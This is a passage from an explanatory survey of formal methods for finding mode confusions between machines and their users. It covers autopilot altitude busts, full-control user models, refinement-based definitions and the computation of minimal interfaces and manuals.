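| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical Speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the target | Altitude Capture | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects Vertical Speed | Vertical Speed | Off | No | Yes |

This is the sequence from the simulator without the captain's earlier switch to the airspeed mode, because the search showed that the switch was unnecessary. Rushby chose the example because he already knew about the event, so finding it again shows that the method works but does not reveal a new fault.

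Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, show why the belief fails by drawing both models as diagrams. Their simplified machine will level off the aircraft in two situations, one with the capture setting armed and one in Altitude Capture, but the user model has a single state for both. When they merge the machine's two situations, selecting Vertical Speed can either leave the merged state or stay in it, so the diagram has an arrow for each. The user model has only the arrow that stays. The simple display for the car transmission failed because of the same kind of ambiguity. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, also used the program to analyse an automation surprise.

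The MD-88 showed its pilots what they needed, unlike the airliner that did not display the altitude at which capture began. When the autopilot entered Altitude Capture, one display window changed to the name of the new mode, and another, which had shown that the capture setting was armed, went blank. A manual that explained this combination would therefore give pilots an adequate user model, provided they had time to read the display before acting.

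### Repairing the autopilot

Designers can also change the autopilot so that the simple user model becomes correct. Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had found the same surprise by searching the autopilot's specification by hand, and proposed a repair. The capture setting would stay armed during Altitude Capture and switch off only when the autopilot entered Altitude Hold. While the setting was armed, the autopilot would enter Altitude Hold on reaching the target, in any pitch mode. If the pilot selected Vertical Speed near the target, the setting would then stay armed and the aircraft would still level off.

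Rushby made these changes in his model and ran the search again, which returned a new counterexample with two events. The pilot arms the capture setting and then selects Altitude Hold, perhaps to pause the climb. Under the repair, entering Altitude Hold disarms the setting, but the pilot still believes it is armed. If she later resumes the climb, the aircraft will climb past its target altitude. The original autopilot did not have this problem in Rushby's model, because selecting Altitude Hold did not change the setting. He found the same flaw in Leveson and Palmer's own specification, so it did not come from how he had translated the repair.

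Leveson and Palmer had not reported this conflict, but they had warned that their repair might interfere with other design goals, for instance by making the autopilot jump rapidly back and forth between pitch modes. If a pilot selected Vertical Speed near the target altitude, the capture setting would still be armed, so the autopilot could return at once to Altitude Capture.

Rushby did not know how the real aircraft behaved when a pilot selected Altitude Hold with the setting armed. He decided that Altitude Hold should only suspend the capture, which would take effect again when the pilot resumed the climb. After he changed the model to do this, the next search found the opposite conflict. The pilot arms the capture setting, the aircraft comes near the target and enters Altitude Capture, and she presses the capture button again to cancel. The setting turns off, so she no longer expects the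 aircraft to level off. But the pitch mode is still Altitude Capture, and the aircraft levels off anyway.

The last conflict depends partly on how Rushby modelled the capture button. In his version, one press arms the setting and the next disarms it, while in Leveson and Palmer's specification the pilot pushes the button in or pulls it out. He suspected that their version had a similar problem, because the button's position could stop matching the setting. He saw no obvious best solution, and for simplicity he made the autopilot ignore the button during Altitude Capture.

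The search then finished without finding an error, after visiting 7 states and firing rules 41 times. Each rule is the model's description of one event. The capture setting can be armed or off in three of the pitch modes, which gives six states, and is always armed in Altitude Capture, which gives the seventh. Five of the six events can occur in all seven states, and the sixth, a press of the capture button, can occur in every state except Altitude Capture, so the total is 5 × 7 + 6 = 41.

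This pass assumes the pilot knows that pressing the capture button during Altitude Capture does nothing. The model's rule for the button updates both the machine and the pilot's belief, and Rushby disabled the whole rule during Altitude Capture, so a press then changes neither. On a real control panel, the pilot would need some sign that the press had no effect, such as a button that would not move. Without one, she could believe that she had cancelled the capture, which is the conflict the change was meant to remove.

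Rushby also warned that he had no idea whether his specification accurately represented the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilots, since he meant it only to explain the approach. The simulator event is independent evidence for the original three-event surprise. The conflicts that appeared after the repair concern a proposed design, and whether they would matter on an aircraft depends on details he did not have. They show that a repair can make a new prediction fail, and that rerunning the search after each change can find this in less than a second.

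### A forgetful pilot and a light

Up to this point, the pilot in Rushby's model never forgets. Rushby next added a rule called "whoops", which can switch the pilot's belief to the opposite value at any moment. It represents a pilot who confidently misremembers whether the capture setting is armed. Murφ found numerous errors, as one would expect.

Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when the capture setting is armed, and changed the pilot's procedure so that she sets her belief to match the light before every action. This tests whether a display lets users recover from memory lapses. The invariant still failed, because the pilot could forget between actions. Rushby argued that her belief has to be right only after she acts, so that she can predict the consequences. He replaced the invariant with a test after each of the four pilot actions, and Murφ found no errors, though the autopilot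 still had to ignore the capture button during Altitude Capture. He concluded that the design would not surprise a forgetful pilot who follows the light, or a pilot who never forgets and does not use it.

The new test is weaker in that it can miss some altitude busts. Suppose the capture setting is off, but the pilot wrongly remembers arming it. She has no reason to touch anything, so she never checks the light, and the aircraft climbs through its target while she waits for it to level off. The test does not count this as an error because she took no action. Rushby's paper contains a separate check that would count it, which requires the autopilot to be in Altitude Hold whenever the pilot expects the capture and the aircraft reaches the target. He reports that this check succeeds only if there are no "whoops" events.

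The light also adds less than it seems to, because the MD-88 already had a window that gave the same information by going blank when the capture setting disarmed. If Rushby had added his light and the new procedure to the original autopilot, the three-event surprise would have disappeared from the results, because the pilot would see that the light was out, select Vertical Speed, and know that the aircraft would not level off.

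The captain in the simulator was surprised even though he had checked his instruments, including the mode display. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of what happened, the autopilot changed modes after he looked but before his hand reached the vertical speed wheel. The display was correct when he read it. In Rushby's rules, the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, so the autopilot cannot change modes in between. To find the captain's mistake in a cockpit with the light, an analyst would have to model looking and acting as separate events.

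## What must a user know to command every function of a machine?

The checks on the two autopilots concerned one prediction, whether the aircraft would level off. Someone who has to use all of a machine's functions needs to know more, including which commands the machine will respond to at every moment. In *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) based a second definition of an adequate user model on this requirement and called it full control.

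### Commands, observations and hidden steps

The definition of full control divides a machine's actions into three kinds, according to whether the user triggers them and whether she notices them. Commands are actions that the user triggers, such as pressing a button. Observations are actions that the machine performs by itself and the user notices. Hidden steps are actions that she neither triggers nor notices. In the car transmission, Combéfis and Pecheur treat lever pushes as commands and automatic shifts as observations, assuming that the driver hears the engine speed change. Heymann and Degani, who sort events into observed, masked and unobserved, would put a lever push and an audible shift in the same category, even though the driver triggers only the push.

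Suppose that a sequence of commands and observations takes the machine to state s and the user model to state u. Let C(s) be the set of commands that the machine can accept in s, and O(s) the set of observations that it can produce next. C(u) and O(u) are the commands and observations that the user model lists in u. The user model gives full control of the machine if, after every sequence that both models can follow,

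C(s) = C(u) and O(s) ⊆ O(u).

The commands must be the same in both models, but the user model may include observations that the machine cannot produce at that point. An analyst can check this with the same search as before, comparing the sets of commands and observations at every pair of states.

The four ways in which the sets can differ show why the two conditions are not alike. In his thesis, Combéfis works through them with a coffee machine and a customer who has some wrong ideas about it:

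| Mismatch | Coffee machine | Full control |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has a command that the user model lacks | The customer does not know that she can insert a coin | Fails |
| The user model has a command that the machine lacks | She tries to insert another coin when the machine will not take one | Fails |
| The machine can produce an observation that the user model lacks | An alert comes on to show that the machine is empty | Fails |
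| The user model has an observation that the machine cannot produce | She is prepared for a free coffee | Passes |

A manual that omits a command is inadequate because the user cannot use a function she does not know about. The omission does not surprise her, since nothing happens until she gives the command. A command that exists only in the manual can surprise her, because she presses the button and the machine does not respond.

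Observations are different because the user does not choose them. She must be ready for any that might occur, but being ready for one that never comes usually does her no harm. Combéfis and Pecheur describe an observation that does not occur as the limiting case of one that is delayed indefinitely. Combéfis concedes that a missing observation can disturb a user who is actively waiting for it.

Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014) point out in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* that the condition on observations resembles a relation from software testing. Under that relation, every output of a program must be one that its specification allows at that point. Full control adds a condition on inputs, because a person has to choose them.

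### A decoder that no manual can explain

For example, a television decoder might have three buttons, "on", "off" and "channel". Pressing "on" makes the decoder try to connect to the broadcaster. If it connects, the viewer can change channels or switch it off. If the connection fails, only "off" works, so she has to switch the decoder off before trying again. The decoder gives no sign of either outcome, so connecting and failing are both hidden steps.

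After the user presses "on", the available commands are {off, channel} if the decoder has connected and {off} if it has failed. Full control requires the user model to list exactly the available commands. No single list can match both sets, so no user model gives full control of this decoder.

One signal repairs it. Suppose that the decoder displays the word "online" at the moment it connects, which turns that hidden step into an observation. A user model with three states is then enough:

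| Decoder | User model | Commands in both | Observations from the decoder | Observations in the user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | OFF | on | none | none |
| Connecting | WAITING | off | online | online |
| Failed | WAITING | off | none | online |
| Connected | WATCHING | off, channel | none | none |

The viewer still cannot tell a slow connection from a failed one, but "off" is the only command that works in either case, so she doesn't need to know which it is to know what she can press. The third row passes only because the condition on observations is inclusion. If the observations had to be equal as well, WAITING would have to match both a decoder that can produce "online" and one that cannot, and the designer would need to add another signal.

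### When an adequate user model exists

Some machines have no full-control user model, which a designer would want to know before anyone writes a manual. Combéfis and Pecheur found a condition on the machine alone, full-control determinism, that determines whether a machine has one. A machine is full-control deterministic if all the states it could be in after the user has seen the same sequence of commands and observations match one another. Two states match if they have the same commands, and if every command or observation they share leads from them to states that also match.

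Whatever the user has seen so far, the available commands must not depend on the machine's hidden choices. A machine without this property has no full-control user model. Suppose the same visible sequence can lead to two states with different commands. A full-control user model can follow any sequence the machine can produce, so it would be in some state after this one, and the commands listed in that state could not match both sets.

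The property is also sufficient. For each visible sequence, the designer can group all the states the machine might be in into a single state of the user model. These states all have the same commands, so she lists those commands for the group, along with every observation that any of the states can produce. The resulting model satisfies both conditions, and it is finite because a finite machine has only finitely many groups of states.

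Full-control determinism is weaker than ordinary determinism. Combéfis and Pecheur give the example of a machine that accepts a command α and then produces either observation β or observation γ, with no advance sign to the user of which it will be. She doesn't need to predict the observation, because she controls neither, and once one appears she knows which state the machine is in. If β and γ were commands instead, she would have to guess which one the machine would accept, and no user model would give full control.

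*A Formal Framework for Design and Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction*, by Combéfis, Pecheur, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Michael Feary, describes a lamp that fails the test. Pressing the switch turns the lamp on, and the user can then press again to turn it off or make it fade. But a hidden fault may put the lamp in a dying state, in which no command works, before it visibly burns out. After one press, the user therefore can't know whether she has two commands or none.

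A program can find such cases by searching the machine model. If it finds none, other programs by the same researchers can generate the smallest full-control user model. The researchers have also applied their framework to a NASA model of an autopilot.

The definition ignores how long hidden steps take. Combéfis and Pecheur count a command as available if the machine can accept it after some hidden steps, even if it can't yet. Suppose the original decoder, without the "online" signal, always connects eventually but takes ten seconds. "Channel" then counts as available as soon as the viewer presses "on", so a user model that lists it gives full control under this definition. But a viewer who presses "channel" after two seconds gets no response.

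### What full control leaves out

Full control requires the user model to have an arrow for everything visible that the machine can do, which is the test for blocking states. It also requires the model to offer no extra commands, which is Degani and Heymann's later test for augmenting states, applied to commands. The definition does not use specification classes, so nothing in it corresponds to the test for error states. A user model can therefore give full control of a machine even if it leaves out something the user badly needs to know.

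A user model can allow full control of a machine without telling the user which mode it is in. Combéfis and Pecheur give an example in which a command α leads to one of two states, one in mode 1 and the other in mode 2, and neither state has any further commands. Full control accepts a user model that merges the two states. A user who needs to know the mode would then be no better off than the pilot whose display did not show whether the aircraft would level off. To cover such cases, Combéfis and Pecheur label each machine state with a mode and require the user model to always give the correct one. This condition is largely independent of full control, so a user model can satisfy either without the other.

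For the transmission, Combéfis and Pecheur's program computed the same user model with and without the extra condition. The model has three states for low speed and one each for medium and high. The condition makes no difference because the lever's commands depend on the speed. The driver can only push the lever up in low speed, can only pull it down in high speed, and can do either in medium, so she must know the speed to know which commands she has.

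This depends on how the analyst describes a lever that will not move. Suppose the driver could instead push the lever up in high speed and pull it down in low, with no effect. The analyst could then model these as commands that leave the machine in the same state, so both commands would be available in every state. A user model with a single state, in which both commands are always possible and any shift may be heard, would then give full control, though a driver who had learned it would know nothing about speeds.

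Combéfis and Pecheur ran into a milder form of the same problem when they modelled a domestic air conditioner from its user manual. Their model had 154 states, and the smallest full-control user model had 27. The user could ignore the fan speed, the swinging of the vents and whether the cooling was running, but had to keep track of the chosen temperature, because "up" does not work at the highest setting and "down" does not work at the lowest. If the modeller instead allows presses at the limits but gives them no effect, the user model no longer needs to include the temperature. How much the user must know therefore depends on whether a press that does nothing counts as a command. An analyst has to settle this by asking whether a button that does nothing would confuse users.

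### Limiting the check to a task

Full control requires users to know a lot because it covers every command, including those they will never need. In *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis describe full-control models as the understanding that perfect operators should reach, and add that the concept does not show how they should reach it.

Combéfis's thesis also has a more flexible variant, which lets the machine have commands that the user does not know about. The equality for commands becomes an inclusion in the direction opposite to the one for observations:

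C(u) ⊆ C(s) and O(s) ⊆ O(u).

The user model must list every observation that could occur, and every command it lists must work. Someone who only switches the decoder on for a relative and off again at night can use a model with two states and the commands "on" and "off". This model satisfies the variant even for the original decoder, which has no "online" signal, because "off" works whether or not the connection has failed. If the task includes changing channels, the model must also list "channel", and the original decoder fails again.

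Under this variant, a user model with no commands would pass if it listed all the observations, so the analyst has to state the task carefully and make sure that the list contains everything the task requires.

The condition remains strict even when the machine is checked only against a task. The slides for *A Formal Framework* describe this check as full control with the roles of commands and observations reversed, and pair the lamp with a user who wants to switch it on and off until it burns out. After the first press, this task requires a second press to be possible. If the lamp is already dying, a second press is not possible, so the pairing fails under a literal reading of the condition. Limiting the check to a task helps when the unpredictable commands lie outside the task, but here the unpredictable command is pressing the switch, which the task requires.

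### Mode confusion as a failed refinement

Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau of the University of Bremen wanted an exact definition of mode confusion, a term the literature had used only informally. Their paper *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002) starts from the principle that the user must not be surprised. The machine must therefore relate to the user's expectations as an implementation does to its specification. It must do nothing that her expectations rule out, and it must not fail to do anything they guarantee. After dialling a number, for example, a caller expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, so silence would surprise her as much as a wrong tone.

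They express this as failures refinement. A failure here is a pair (t, X), where t is a sequence of events and X is a set of events that the machine may refuse after t. The machine refines the user's expectations if those expectations allow every sequence the machine can produce and every one of its failures.

Before the comparison, the analyst passes the machine's behaviour through a description of the user's senses, because users can be surprised only by what they perceive. The analyst then reduces both sides of the comparison to what matters for safety. For a robotic wheelchair, Bredereke and Lankenau replaced speeds between −42 and 84 centimetres per second with "standing still", "slow" and "fast". They say a mode confusion exists if refinement fails between these simplified descriptions, and an automation surprise if it fails only between the detailed ones. The simplification partly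 serves the same purpose as Heymann and Degani's specification classes, but it groups events instead of states, and the analyst chooses the groups for safety rather than for a particular task.

The definition also separates mode confusions by cause, according to which part of the comparison has gone wrong:

- The user has learned something false about the machine, as pilots would from the autopilot manual that Degani and colleagues checked.
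- She knows the machine correctly but leaves out something relevant to safety when she simplifies.
- She misses or misperceives an event, like the captain in the MD-88 simulator, whose autopilot changed modes after he had looked at the display.
- She has the right model but loses her place in it, like Rushby's forgetful pilot.

The 2002 paper listed only the first three of these causes. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, added the fourth and applied the method to the wheelchair, which its occupant drives with a joystick while a computer brakes and steers around obstacles. They modelled Lankenau's own expectations, since he had driven the wheelchair a great deal.

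They found one problem before running any search, because they had to write down what the occupant can see. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings outward and may come close to an obstacle behind his head. The computer then intervenes, for no reason he can see. The search later found two problems they had not known about. The first is that Lankenau had assumed the wheels straighten whenever the wheelchair stands still, but the occupant can turn them with the joystick before moving off. The second is that the occupant feels the joystick move at once but the wheelchair respond a little later, so he can give a second command before he notices the effect of the first.

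The classification matters because the causes need different remedies. Lankenau could correct his belief about the wheels by learning the rule. For the obstacle behind his head, Bredereke and Lankenau suggested a light that comes on while the computer is avoiding something. They had no good remedy for the difference in speed between the senses, except to keep the wheelchair slow enough that it doesn't matter. After they corrected the descriptions and assumed delays were negligible, the search covered about 100,000 states and found no further mode confusion. They note that this result holds only for this user, and only while his mental model stays the same.

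### Different verdicts on the same decoder

The decoder with the "online" signal is enough to show that the three definitions differ. Each row of the table below is a different user model for this decoder. All four models allow for the "online" signal, and the refinement column assumes that every event is relevant to safety and that the viewer perceives them all.

| What the viewer has learned | Error and blocking states, if she must know whether the decoder is on | Error and blocking states, if she must know whether the connection has failed | Full control | Refinement |
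|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Channel" works whenever the decoder is on | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Channel" works once "online" appears, which it always does unless she switches off first | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "Channel" works once "online" appears, which it may never do | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| While the decoder is on, "channel" may or may not work | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

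In the first row, the viewer presses "channel" too early and nothing happens. The search for error and blocking states does not include this action, and her belief that the decoder is on remains true throughout.

The second and third rows differ only in what she expects of the signal. Full control cannot express that difference, since listing an observation means only that it could occur. Refinement can, because if she is certain that "online" will appear and the connection fails, the decoder does not show a signal she counted on. Which verdict is more useful depends on what she does while she waits. A viewer who switches off after a minute loses little, but an operator waiting for a signal that a valve has closed may be in danger if she believes the signal must come.

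The last row shows how little refinement can require. Bredereke and Lankenau explain that a user who knows she cannot predict what will happen will not be surprised. This applies to a viewer who has learned that the button may or may not work, and to the owner of the original decoder without the signal, if somebody has told her the same thing. At the extreme, a user who believes that anything may happen at any time would pass the refinement check for every machine. Bredereke and Lankenau prefer to count this kind of ignorance separately from confusion, though they recommend removing hidden choices from the machine because keeping several possibilities in mind quickly overloads people. The last row fails full control because the viewer cannot list the commands she has.

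The refinement verdicts also depend on what the analyst considers relevant. If the analyst decides that only the power matters and removes "channel" and "online" from both descriptions, they describe only a device that the viewer switches on and off, and all four user models pass.

No user model passes the check if the viewer must know whether the connection has failed, because a failed decoder looks the same to her as one that is still connecting. Even if she has full control and expects every event correctly, she cannot know whether to keep waiting or to switch the decoder off and try again. To tell her, the designer would have to add a second signal that appears when the connection fails.

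## Can the simplest adequate interface and manual be computed?

A designer who checks a proposed interface learns where it fails, but not what would work instead. Heymann and Degani developed a method that uses the machine model and the specification classes to compute interfaces and user models that pass the check and cannot be reduced further. It starts from the complete machine model, merges the states that the user does not need to tell apart, and then works out which events the display can hide or mask.

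### Finding states that a user can safely confuse

Heymann and Degani call two states compatible if they belong to the same specification class and any sequence of events possible from both ends in the same class whichever of them it starts from. A user who mixes up two compatible states will still predict every class correctly. Sequences possible from only one of the states do not count, because there is no second outcome to confuse with the first.

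A program cannot try every sequence, so it uses a merger table, which has one cell for each pair of states. The technique comes from research on simplifying switching circuits in the 1950s. The program fills in the table as follows:

1. Reject every pair whose states belong to different classes.
2. Reject a pair if an event that can happen in both states leads to a pair already on the rejected list.
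3. Repeat step 2 until a round produces no new rejections. The remaining pairs are compatible.

The eight states of the car transmission form 28 pairs. In 21 of them the two states belong to different speeds, so the program rejects these at once. The other seven come out like this:

| Pair | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | A push up leads to medium from L1 and to high from L3 | Rejected |
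| L2 and L3 | A push up leads to medium from L2 and to high from L3 | Rejected |
| L1 and L2 | An automatic up-shift leads to L2 and L3, a rejected pair | Rejected |
| M1 and M2 | A push up leads to two different modes of high, which are compatible | Compatible |
| H1 and H2, H1 and H3, H2 and H3 | No shared event leads to a rejected pair | Compatible |

L1 and L2 cannot share a label. A push up leads to medium from both, but after one more automatic up-shift the transmission is in L2 or L3, and the next push leads to medium from L2 and to high from L3. No two of the three low modes are compatible, so every display that divides low speed into two parts must fail, not only the one Heymann and Degani tried.

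A larger set of states is compatible if every pair in it is. The program builds sets of three from the pairs, sets of four from the sets of three, and so on. It keeps the maximal sets, those that no larger compatible set contains. For the transmission, the maximal sets are (L1), (L2), (L3), (M1, M2) and (H1, H2, H3).

The states of the user model are maximal sets that form a minimal cover, meaning that together they include every machine state and would miss at least one if any set were removed. The transmission needs all five of its maximal sets. For each set and each event, the program collects all the machine states that the event can lead to and draws an arrow to a set that contains them all. For example, a push up from (M1, M2) leads to (H1, H2, H3). Heymann and Degani ran the check on the finished user model and found no error or blocking states. Combéfis and Pecheur arrived at the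 same five groups for full control.

### Deciding what the display has to show

The display comes last. Heymann and Degani apply two rules to the reduced model:

- The display can hide an event that never changes the state of the user model, because the user would have nothing to update when she saw it.
- The display can mask a group of events under one sign if every change of state that one of them can cause, the others can cause too.

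Neither rule simplifies the transmission's display. Automatic shifts affect the user model only in low speed, so the driver has to see them there. A display with five labels (LOW 1, LOW 2, LOW 3, MEDIUM and HIGH) could meet this requirement, since it would change on an automatic shift only in low speed.

The method assumes that the designer can display any event. If the vehicle had no sensor for the torque mode, the computed user model would still be correct, but no driver could follow it.

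The computation can also show that a small change to the machine would help more than a better display. If a push up from L3 led to medium, as it does from L1 and L2, all three low modes would be compatible. The user model would then need only three states, and the display could hide every automatic shift.

### A machine whose groups overlap

Heymann and Degani's other example is an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions. The user has to tell apart three classes, consisting of states 1, 2, 3 and 5, states 4 and 6, and states 7, 8 and 9. The method finds a single minimal cover. The text says that it has four sets, but it lists five, which become the user-model states A to E:

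| User-model state | Machine states |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 |
| B | 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 4, 6 |
| D | 7, 8 |
| E | 9 |

Heymann and Degani point out that state 3 belongs to two sets, and so does state 5, according to their list. This can happen because compatibility is not transitive. State 3 is compatible with both 1 and 2, but 1 and 2 are not compatible with each other. Some sequence of events must therefore lead from 1 into one class and from 2 into another. That sequence cannot be possible from 3, or 3 would be incompatible with 1 or 2.

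In the reduced model, one event occurs only as an arrow from A back to A, so the display can hide it. Two others, γ and δ, always have the same effect, so the display can use one sign for both. The final user model has five states and 16 transitions and passes the check.

Heymann and Degani concede that such a model is "not necessarily intuitive or easily correlated with the underlying system". They chose the names A to E arbitrarily, because the groups do not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise as a mode. When the machine is in state 3, the correct label may be A or B, depending on how the machine got there. A user can rely on the labels to predict the next class, but would be puzzled if they took them for descriptions of the machine's condition.

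### Several answers, and the cost of finding the smallest

A machine can also have more than one minimal cover. Suppose six states belong to one class and form a ring, in which each state is compatible only with its two neighbours. The sets (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) form a minimal cover, and so do (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 1). The choice of cover affects which events the display can hide. If an automatic event occurs only in state 1 and takes the machine to state 2, the display can hide it with the first cover but not with the second.

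The four sets (1, 2), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 6) are also a minimal cover, since dropping any of them would leave a state out. Heymann and Degani call a user model "best" if it cannot be reduced further, even if another model has fewer states. They leave the choice among such models to designers, who can consider users' preferences and ease of implementation.

The step that draws the arrows can fail. Some maximal compatible set always contains all the states to which an event can lead, but the minimal cover may leave that set out, although Heymann and Degani write that the cover will always include such a set. Suppose that the only compatible pairs among four states are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The minimal cover is (1, 2) and (3, 4). If an event leads from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, its arrow from (1, 2) needs a set that contains both 2 and 3, and the cover has none. Adding (2, 3) solves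 the problem here but makes the user model larger. In circuit theory, a cover that contains all the sets its arrows need is called closed. Both of Heymann and Degani's computed models passed the check, so the problem did not affect their examples, but it is a reason to run the check on every computed model.

All these complications arise because a machine can be partially specified, meaning that some events are impossible in some states. If every event could happen in every state, the compatible groups would never overlap, and a program could quickly find the one smallest user model. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that finding the smallest equivalent of a partially specified machine is NP-complete. The running time of every known algorithm for such problems can grow exponentially in the worst case.

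The merger table takes little computation, since even a machine with 1,000 states has only 499,500 pairs of states. But the number of maximal sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose a class of 60 states consists of twenty trios, and two states are incompatible exactly when they belong to the same trio. Every maximal set then takes one state from each trio, which gives 3²⁰ sets, about 3.5 billion. Heymann and Degani's examples are much too small to have this problem.

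### Computing a user model for full control

For full control, a user model must list exactly the available commands and at least the possible observations. Programs that compute such a model take the interface as given, including which steps it hides, so they cannot produce a better interface if that one is inadequate.

Combéfis and Pecheur started from bisimulation, a standard test of whether two states behave alike. Two states pass if each can match every step the other can take, and the matching steps always lead to states that also pass. Full control permits more merging than bisimulation does, because the user model can merge two states with different observations as long as their commands always match. Maudoux and colleagues give the example of a reactor with two different running states that have no pressure warning. The smallest full-control user model merges them because they allow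 the same commands and their observations do not conflict.

Heymann and Degani's rule is looser about commands. It can merge a state where a button works with one where it doesn't, as long as the classes agree, and the resulting user model will show the button as available in both. Degani and Heymann's 2007 test for augmenting states detects this fault.

One of the programs in Combéfis's thesis adapts an algorithm by Paige and Tarjan that works in the opposite direction from the merger table. The program removes the hidden steps from the machine model, begins with a few large groups of states, and splits a group whenever its members behave differently. Grouping is harder when an observation can occur in some states but not in others. Suppose that a beep in state X makes a reset button available, a beep in state Y does not, and state Z never beeps. If the three states have the same commands,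 Z can share a group with either X or Y, but X and Y cannot be in the same group. The program has to choose a group for Z, so a machine can have several smallest full-control user models too.

### Learning the user model from sequences

Another of Combéfis's programs learns the user model with L*, an algorithm that reconstructs a state machine from answers about sequences of events. One program, the learner, submits a sequence, and another, the teacher, indicates whether the machine should accept it. When the learner has enough answers, it proposes a state machine. The teacher either confirms the proposal or returns a sequence on which it is wrong, and the learner uses that sequence to improve it.

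For full control, the teacher needs three possible answers. Combéfis proved that, for any machine that has a full-control user model, a deterministic user model gives full control exactly when it allows every sequence the machine can produce, and departs from the machine only by adding observations. So the teacher looks for the first event in the sequence that the machine could not produce at that point:

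- If there is none, the user model must accept the sequence.
- If that event is a command, the user model must reject the sequence.
- If that event is an observation, the user model may do either.

The television decoder with the "online" signal shows how states emerge from these answers. Each row of the table below gives the teacher's answers when the learner adds one more event to a sequence:

| Sequence so far | on | off | channel | online |
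|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Accept | Reject | Reject | Either |
| on | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| on, online | Reject | Accept | Accept | Either |
| on, off | Accept | Reject | Reject | Either |

The first three rows differ, so the user model needs at least three states. The last row is the same as the first, so the learner can treat switching on and off again as a return to the start. This gives the states OFF, WAITING and WATCHING.

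The teacher fails on the original decoder, which has no signal and no full-control user model, because the user model would have to both accept and reject the sequence "on, channel".

When the answer for a sequence is "either", the learner can choose how to classify that sequence, and its choice affects the size of the resulting model. If it treated "either" as a third kind of behaviour, it would keep two states separate even when they differed only in whether the machine could beep. To find the smallest user model, it has to classify these sequences in whatever way merges the most states. This is again the problem of minimising a partially specified machine, so learning does not avoid the worst-case complexity.

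### Size as a measure of complexity

The size of the smallest adequate user model is a natural measure of how complicated a machine is for its users, because no correct manual for the same task can have fewer states. The measure works best for comparing two versions of one machine. For example, making L3 behave like L1 and L2 would reduce the transmission model that the driver has to learn from five states to three.

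The number of states is a poor guide to which machines are harder to learn. The air conditioner's smallest full-control model has 27 states, partly because it tracks the chosen temperature. But users don't need to learn the temperatures one by one, because one rule covers them all: "up" adds a degree and "down" takes one away. The nine-state machine's user model has only five states, but no such rule helps with A and B.

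Maudoux and colleagues instead measure the complexity of a full-control user model by the smallest number of basic pieces, or lessons, from which a learner could reconstruct it. Each piece is a simple sequence, a loop, a sequence that ends in a loop, or a pair of branches that meet again. The model for their reactor needs seven.

They first worked this out for a lamp, in a 2015 paper that appeared in a volume edited by Weyers, Bowen and colleagues (2015), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Formal Methods for Human Computer Interaction 2015*. The user can switch the lamp on and off, smash it and replace it, and it may burn out while it is on. Its model splits into four pieces:

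- The user can switch the lamp on and off repeatedly.
- She can smash it and replace it.
- She can switch it on, see it burn out and replace it.
- Smashing the lamp leaves it in the same state as switching it on and seeing it burn out.

A learner needs only three of them. If she knows that a smashed lamp and a burnt-out lamp are in the same state, and that she can replace a smashed one, she can work out that she can replace a burnt-out one.

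### Teaching the model in stages

Teaching a full-control user model in a single lesson is impractical, because a new operator would have to learn all of it before using the machine. Maudoux and colleagues therefore wanted lessons that each let the learner use the machine without surprises. They use the more flexible variant of full control, which lets the user be unaware of some commands.

They describe learning with a merge operator, which combines two user models. It joins their starting states, and whenever the same event leads from two joined states, it joins the resulting states too. Suppose one lesson teaches a reactor's operator to start and stop it, and another teaches her to start it and then raise the control rods as often as she likes. After both, she can start the reactor, raise the rods, stop it and start it again, although neither lesson contains that sequence. A simple choice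 between the two models would not allow this. Maudoux and colleagues compare such a choice to learning addition and multiplication without being able to use both in the same calculation.

A basic piece may not be safe on its own. Somebody who has learned only to switch the lamp on and off will be surprised when it burns out, so each lesson also has to include every observation that could occur along the way. Maudoux and colleagues prove that any machine with a full-control user model has a finite set of such lessons that together give full control. Each lesson, and every combination of them, protects the learner from surprise, so an instructor can teach them in any order.

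This protection is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. An operator who has taken only the lesson on starting and stopping the reactor knows that a pressure warning may appear, but not what to do about it. Maudoux and colleagues suggest that she could read the manual or ask a more experienced colleague. In their model, however, an emergency shutdown can follow a warning after a delay, and they treat the delay as a command from the operator. The lesson can therefore leave it out, even though time passes whatever she does. If she waited, she could face a shutdown that the lesson had not mentioned. Maudoux and colleagues acknowledge that handling the passage of time needs more advanced techniques.

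The proof also does not cover two operators who share one control panel but have learned different lessons. Each would see the machine respond to commands that are missing from her own model.

Whether people combine lessons as the merge operator does is an open question. Maudoux and colleagues support this assumption with examples and intuition, not experiments on learners. The lessons may also be strange ones to teach. In their paper in the volume edited by Weyers and colleagues, they say that the lessons are not guaranteed to match any meaningful goal of the user, so a valid first lesson for the lamp would be how to smash it and replace it.

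## Do real users hold the model that is checked?

The check compares a machine with a user model that an analyst has written down. Degani and colleagues took their user model of the airliner's autopilot mostly from its training manuals, Rushby guessed at what a pilot might believe, and Bredereke and Lankenau described Lankenau's own expectations of the wheelchair. The main objection to the method is that an ordinary user may hold none of these models.

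Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that engineers can model machines because they design them. People are much harder to model, since human behaviour has psychological, neurological and social causes that are difficult to formalise. An engineer who doubts a rule in a machine model can look it up in the specification or try it on the machine, but there is no specification against which to check a model of a pilot.

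### What a failure implies

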